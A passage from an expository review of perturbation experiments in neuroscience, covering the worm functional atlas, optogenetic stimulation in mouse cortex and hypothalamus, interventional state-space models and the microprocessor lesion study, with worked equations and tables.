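Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head, and 1,310 of them (6 percent) met their strict criterion for a functional connection. They tested separately for the reliable absence of a response, and many pairs passed neither test, so 6 percent is a lower bound. About 11 percent of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably also an underestimate, because a silent neuron can't become visibly quieter.

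### Measured responses and the wiring diagram

Neuron pairs with a direct physical connection were more likely to respond, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between them grew longer. Yet many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and the functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram.

This can happen because a measured response includes every path between two neurons. In a linear network that settles to a steady state, let W hold the strengths of the direct connections and let u be the stimulation. The response is then

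x = u + Wu + W²u + W³u + …

where each further term adds the paths that are one step longer. Suppose neuron A excites B and C, each with a strength of 1, and C inhibits B with a strength of −1. Activating A by 1 changes B by 1 − 1 = 0, so a direct connection produces no response. Without the direct connection from A to B, the same stimulation would lower B by 1. The atlas thus measures total effects, while the wiring diagram shows only which direct effects are possible.

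For a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the wiring diagram with activity travelling along all paths. The predictions still agreed poorly with the measured responses (R² below zero). Fitting the strength and sign of every wired connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, such as its timescales, but the simulation also left out signals that travel outside the wiring.

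Neurons can signal to cells they don't touch by releasing chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid. To study these signals, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms without UNC-31, a protein needed for one major form of this release. The mutants had a smaller share of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

The neuron RID, for example, has few and weak outgoing connections, but activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that would not be expected to respond from the wiring alone. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. Across the whole atlas, 53 pairs of neurons responded reliably in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in mutants. The mutation affects the whole animal throughout its life, so a missing response could be an indirect effect. However, in most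 of these pairs, the stimulated neuron produces a signalling molecule for which the other has a receptor, so signalling outside the wiring is a likely explanation.

The measured responses also predicted correlations in spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The best prediction came from a simulation that drove only six neurons, though Randi and colleagues chose those six to give the best match. The modified worms were much less active than normal ones, so signals may spread differently in a healthy, moving animal. The experiment activated one neuron at a time, so it didn't measure the combined effects that multi-perturbation Shapley analysis would require.

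### How stimulated cells affect their neighbours in mouse cortex

In *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024) activated groups of ten excitatory neurons in mice looking at a grey screen. They tested 160 groups in 13 mice, activating each group at least 11 times, and recorded the surrounding excitatory neurons.

Stray light could have activated nearby cells directly, so Oldenburg and colleagues measured how precisely they could target a neuron and excluded every cell within reach of the light. In other mice, only some neurons had the light-sensitive protein. Cells beyond the light's reach responded the same way whether or not they had the protein, so their responses must have come through the network.

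Activating a group of neurons slightly suppressed the population on average. But mean fluorescence, a measure of activity, rose by 4.4 percent in cells less than 30 micrometres from a stimulated neuron and fell by 1.3 percent in cells 50 to 150 micrometres away. Tightly packed groups suppressed their surroundings more than scattered ones, and the effect on nearby cells also depended on whether those cells preferred lines of the same orientation as the stimulated cells.

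Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that neighbouring excitatory cells send input to the same inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the wider area. Their computational model with this kind of wiring reproduced the main results. But they recorded only excitatory neurons, so the role of the inhibitory ones is an inference.

Inhibitory neurons can also respond in the opposite direction from the stimulation. Take one excitatory population E and one inhibitory population I, and stimulate I with an extra input of 1. Let the changes in their steady activity satisfy

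ΔE = 1.5 ΔE − ΔI

ΔI = ΔE + 1

The solution is ΔE = −2 and ΔI = −1. The extra input makes I suppress E, which then excites I so much less that I's activity also falls. If E did not excite itself, I would rise by 0.5. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Patterned perturbation of inhibition can reveal the dynamical structure of neural processing*, note that experiments have found this paradoxical effect in several areas of mouse cortex. In their simulations, stimulating inhibitory cells at random revealed only the average effect. To test whether each subnetwork depends on its own inhibition, they had to match stimulation strength to the cells' preferred orientations.

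### Pushing activity along and away from an attractor

When a perturbation pushes a network's activity off a line attractor, the activity returns to the line, but it keeps any shift along the line. Recordings from the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, suggested that some neurons in male mice have such an attractor and that the position of their activity along it tracks how aggressive the mouse is. However, a slowly rising input from another brain region could have produced the same recordings.

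To separate these explanations, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) held a mouse's head still while it watched other mice fight (*Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*). They summarized the recorded activity with a model that had one slow dimension, along the proposed line, and one faster one. After removing the other mice, they activated the five neurons that contributed most to one of these dimensions, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

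| Neurons activated | Result |
|---|---|
| Slow dimension | Activity built up from pulse to pulse and decayed slowly |
| Fast dimension | Activity left the line during each pulse and then returned |
| Slow dimension, then fast dimension | Activity returned to the new position on the line |
| Random neurons outside both groups | Activity did not move along either dimension |

The estimated time constants of the slow dimension were roughly 50 to 200 seconds. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82 percent of a pulse remains after 20 seconds, so three pulses of size 1 given 20 seconds apart would produce peaks of 1, 1.82 and 2.49. With a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 2 percent would remain and the peaks would hardly grow. Activity in the mice stopped building up after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has a limited length.

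The third row of the table is especially informative because a system with a single resting state would have returned to its baseline. The build-up also appeared in slow-dimension neurons that the light did not target, even after Vinograd and colleagues excluded cells within 50 micrometres of a target. The activity therefore does not depend on the sight of fighting, and lasting changes inside the stimulated cells cannot fully explain it. A loop through an unrecorded brain region could still help sustain it. The stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour, so this experiment supports the existence of the attractor more directly than the claim that the attractor encodes an emotional state.

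Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, distinguish within-manifold perturbations, which produce natural patterns of activity, from outside-manifold perturbations, which produce patterns the circuit would not normally show. Vinograd and colleagues describe activating the fast-dimension neurons as "off-manifold", by which they mean away from the line. Natural activity also moves in that direction when an intruder arrives, so the perturbation did not necessarily create an unnatural state.

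*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports a similar test in freely moving female mice. Briefly silencing the hypothalamic neurons pushed their activity off the line attractor, and it then returned to the nearest fixed point. A model fitted only to unperturbed activity predicted this return.

### State-space models with interventions

A state-space model explains recordings from many neurons using a few hidden variables and a rule for how they change. Very different rules can fit the same recordings. Suppose two hidden variables do not affect each other:

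x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t)

We can describe the same system using z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂, which gives

z₁(t+1) = 0.9 z₁(t) − 0.4 z₂(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.5 z₂(t)

Now z₂ appears to inhibit z₁. With a suitable change in how the hidden variables produce the recordings, both models predict identical data.

Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, use stimulation to choose between such descriptions. Their model has the form

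x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

where u is the stimulation, B determines which hidden variables it reaches, g is the ordinary rule, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m is 0 for a stimulated variable and 1 for the others, so stimulation cuts a variable off from its past, like the do-operator described earlier. In the example, stimulating x₂ alone leaves x₁ unchanged but makes both z₁ and z₂ jump, so the two descriptions no longer fit equally well.

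The 2025 theory required a linear g and a piecewise-linear relation between hidden variables and recordings. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, extended it to nonlinear rules and smooth relations. Apart from some technical requirements, their proof assumes the following:

- Different hidden states produce different noiseless recordings.
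- The noise in the hidden variables is Gaussian, and the next state depends only on the present state and the stimulation.
- The hidden state can take any value under every kind of stimulation.
- Stimulation completely replaces the influence of a variable's past.
- For every pair of hidden variables, some stimulation affects exactly one of them.

With unlimited data, the recordings then determine the hidden variables except for their order, scale and zero point. If the experiment always stimulates two variables together, the data may not separate them.

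Nejatbakhsh and Wang found that their model outperformed ordinary state-space models on recordings from mice and macaques. Tolle and colleagues then compared linear and nonlinear versions on 1,371 trials from one macaque. About half of the trials included electrical stimulation at one or more of 12 sites in the prefrontal cortex. The nonlinear model predicted the responses better when given only the activity before stimulation.

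They also tested the models on data from one person with epilepsy, leaving every trial from one of the 50 stimulation sites out of training. At that site, predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. The test had only ten trials, and the nearest site used in training was 3.5 millimetres away. The theory does not cover unseen sites, so this result is evidence that the nonlinear model can interpolate usefully between sites, but not that it identified the correct mechanism.

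The assumption about replacing a variable's past is also doubtful for electrical stimulation, which normally adds current to a circuit that still receives its other inputs. In simulations, the method tolerated some departure from this assumption, but nobody knows how large the departure was in the recordings.

### Recurrent models tested on silenced circuits

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, the cortical modelling study in the previous section, shows why a good fit to unperturbed activity is not enough to predict the effects of a perturbation. Its models were fitted only to unperturbed activity, from one feedforward circuit and one with feedback. The table gives the distance between modelled and true activity in the area that the perturbation did not target (lower is better).

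| Model | Feedforward, normal | Feedforward, perturbed | Feedback, normal | Feedback, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent network | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| With biological constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Same, but neurons can both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Same, but inhibition reaches other areas | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Same, but without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

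The standard network fitted normal activity best but failed badly under perturbation. The most useful constraints were that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. Spiking made less difference. Some estimates are very uncertain, such as 1.15 ± 1.07 for the standard network, but in recordings from mice, too, the constrained model did better on perturbed trials and the standard one on normal trials.

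Researchers can also use a model that predicts the effects of perturbations well to choose new ones. The study used the gradients of a simulated mouse's movement to choose a few dozen neurons to stimulate briefly, and this stimulation changed the movement. An experiment in a living animal would have to deal with errors in the fitted model and stimulation that misses its targets.

### Designing stimuli that reveal hidden dynamics

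Some patterns of activity fade so quickly that ordinary recordings contain little information about them. If one pattern follows x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise, the uncertainty in an estimate of a is roughly

standard error ≈ σ / √Σx(t)²

where σ is the size of the noise. With σ = 0.1 and a sum of 1, the error is 0.1. Stimulation that raises the sum to 25 lowers the error to 0.02. The stimulation has to excite that particular pattern, since strengthening another one would not help.

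In *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) use this kind of reasoning to choose the shape and timing of a stimulus. In their simulations, designed stimuli gave much more accurate estimates of connections than conventional stimuli did. Their method assumes linear dynamics and a known relation between stimulus and neurons. Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues address the related problem of choosing which groups of neurons to stimulate with light.

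Tolle and colleagues tested simpler stimulation choices in a simulated system with two resting states. Recovery of the hidden variables rose from near chance without stimulation to nearly perfect with about 600 pulses. For a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength helped most, and irregular timing also helped. A model could reconstruct the recordings almost perfectly even when it had the hidden variables wrong. Its accuracy in predicting a whole trial from the starting state was a much better guide to whether it had them right.

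### Perturbing a microprocessor

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a brain, so it is hard to tell whether an experiment has found it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor family used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, and the simulation gives access to all 3,510 of its main switching transistors.

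In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on in a simulated chip and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Neuroscientists would call this a lesion study, although it fixes a component at one value instead of removing it.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
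|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need while starting up. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". The intervention showed that the game could not start with the transistor stuck on, but not what the transistor computes or whether a fourth game would need it.

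The experiment was also limited because it recorded only whether a picture appeared in each run and did not follow the change through the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if experimenters could control exactly which instructions the processor was running, or already suspected that it contained adders. In the second case, they could overwrite the carry signal in a suspected adder and check whether the sum changed by the right amount.

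*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point in 2014 with an imaginary study of computers damaged by hammer blows. Mapping which parts the display or the disks need would not explain how a computer works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise argues that the microprocessor study had enough data but lacked a theory of what the chip's structures do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) instead proposes a standard for success, which requires a faithful but compressed description and is tied to finding minimal interventions. A complete simulation of the chip would not meet this standard by itself.

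In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison between the chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading", because brains are more variable and have far more redundancy. These differences limit what we can learn about brains from the chip, but they don't make single lesions in brains easier to interpret. Redundancy can hide the contribution of a lesioned part, as backup heads do in GPT-2, and variability means experimenters need more trials to detect any effect.
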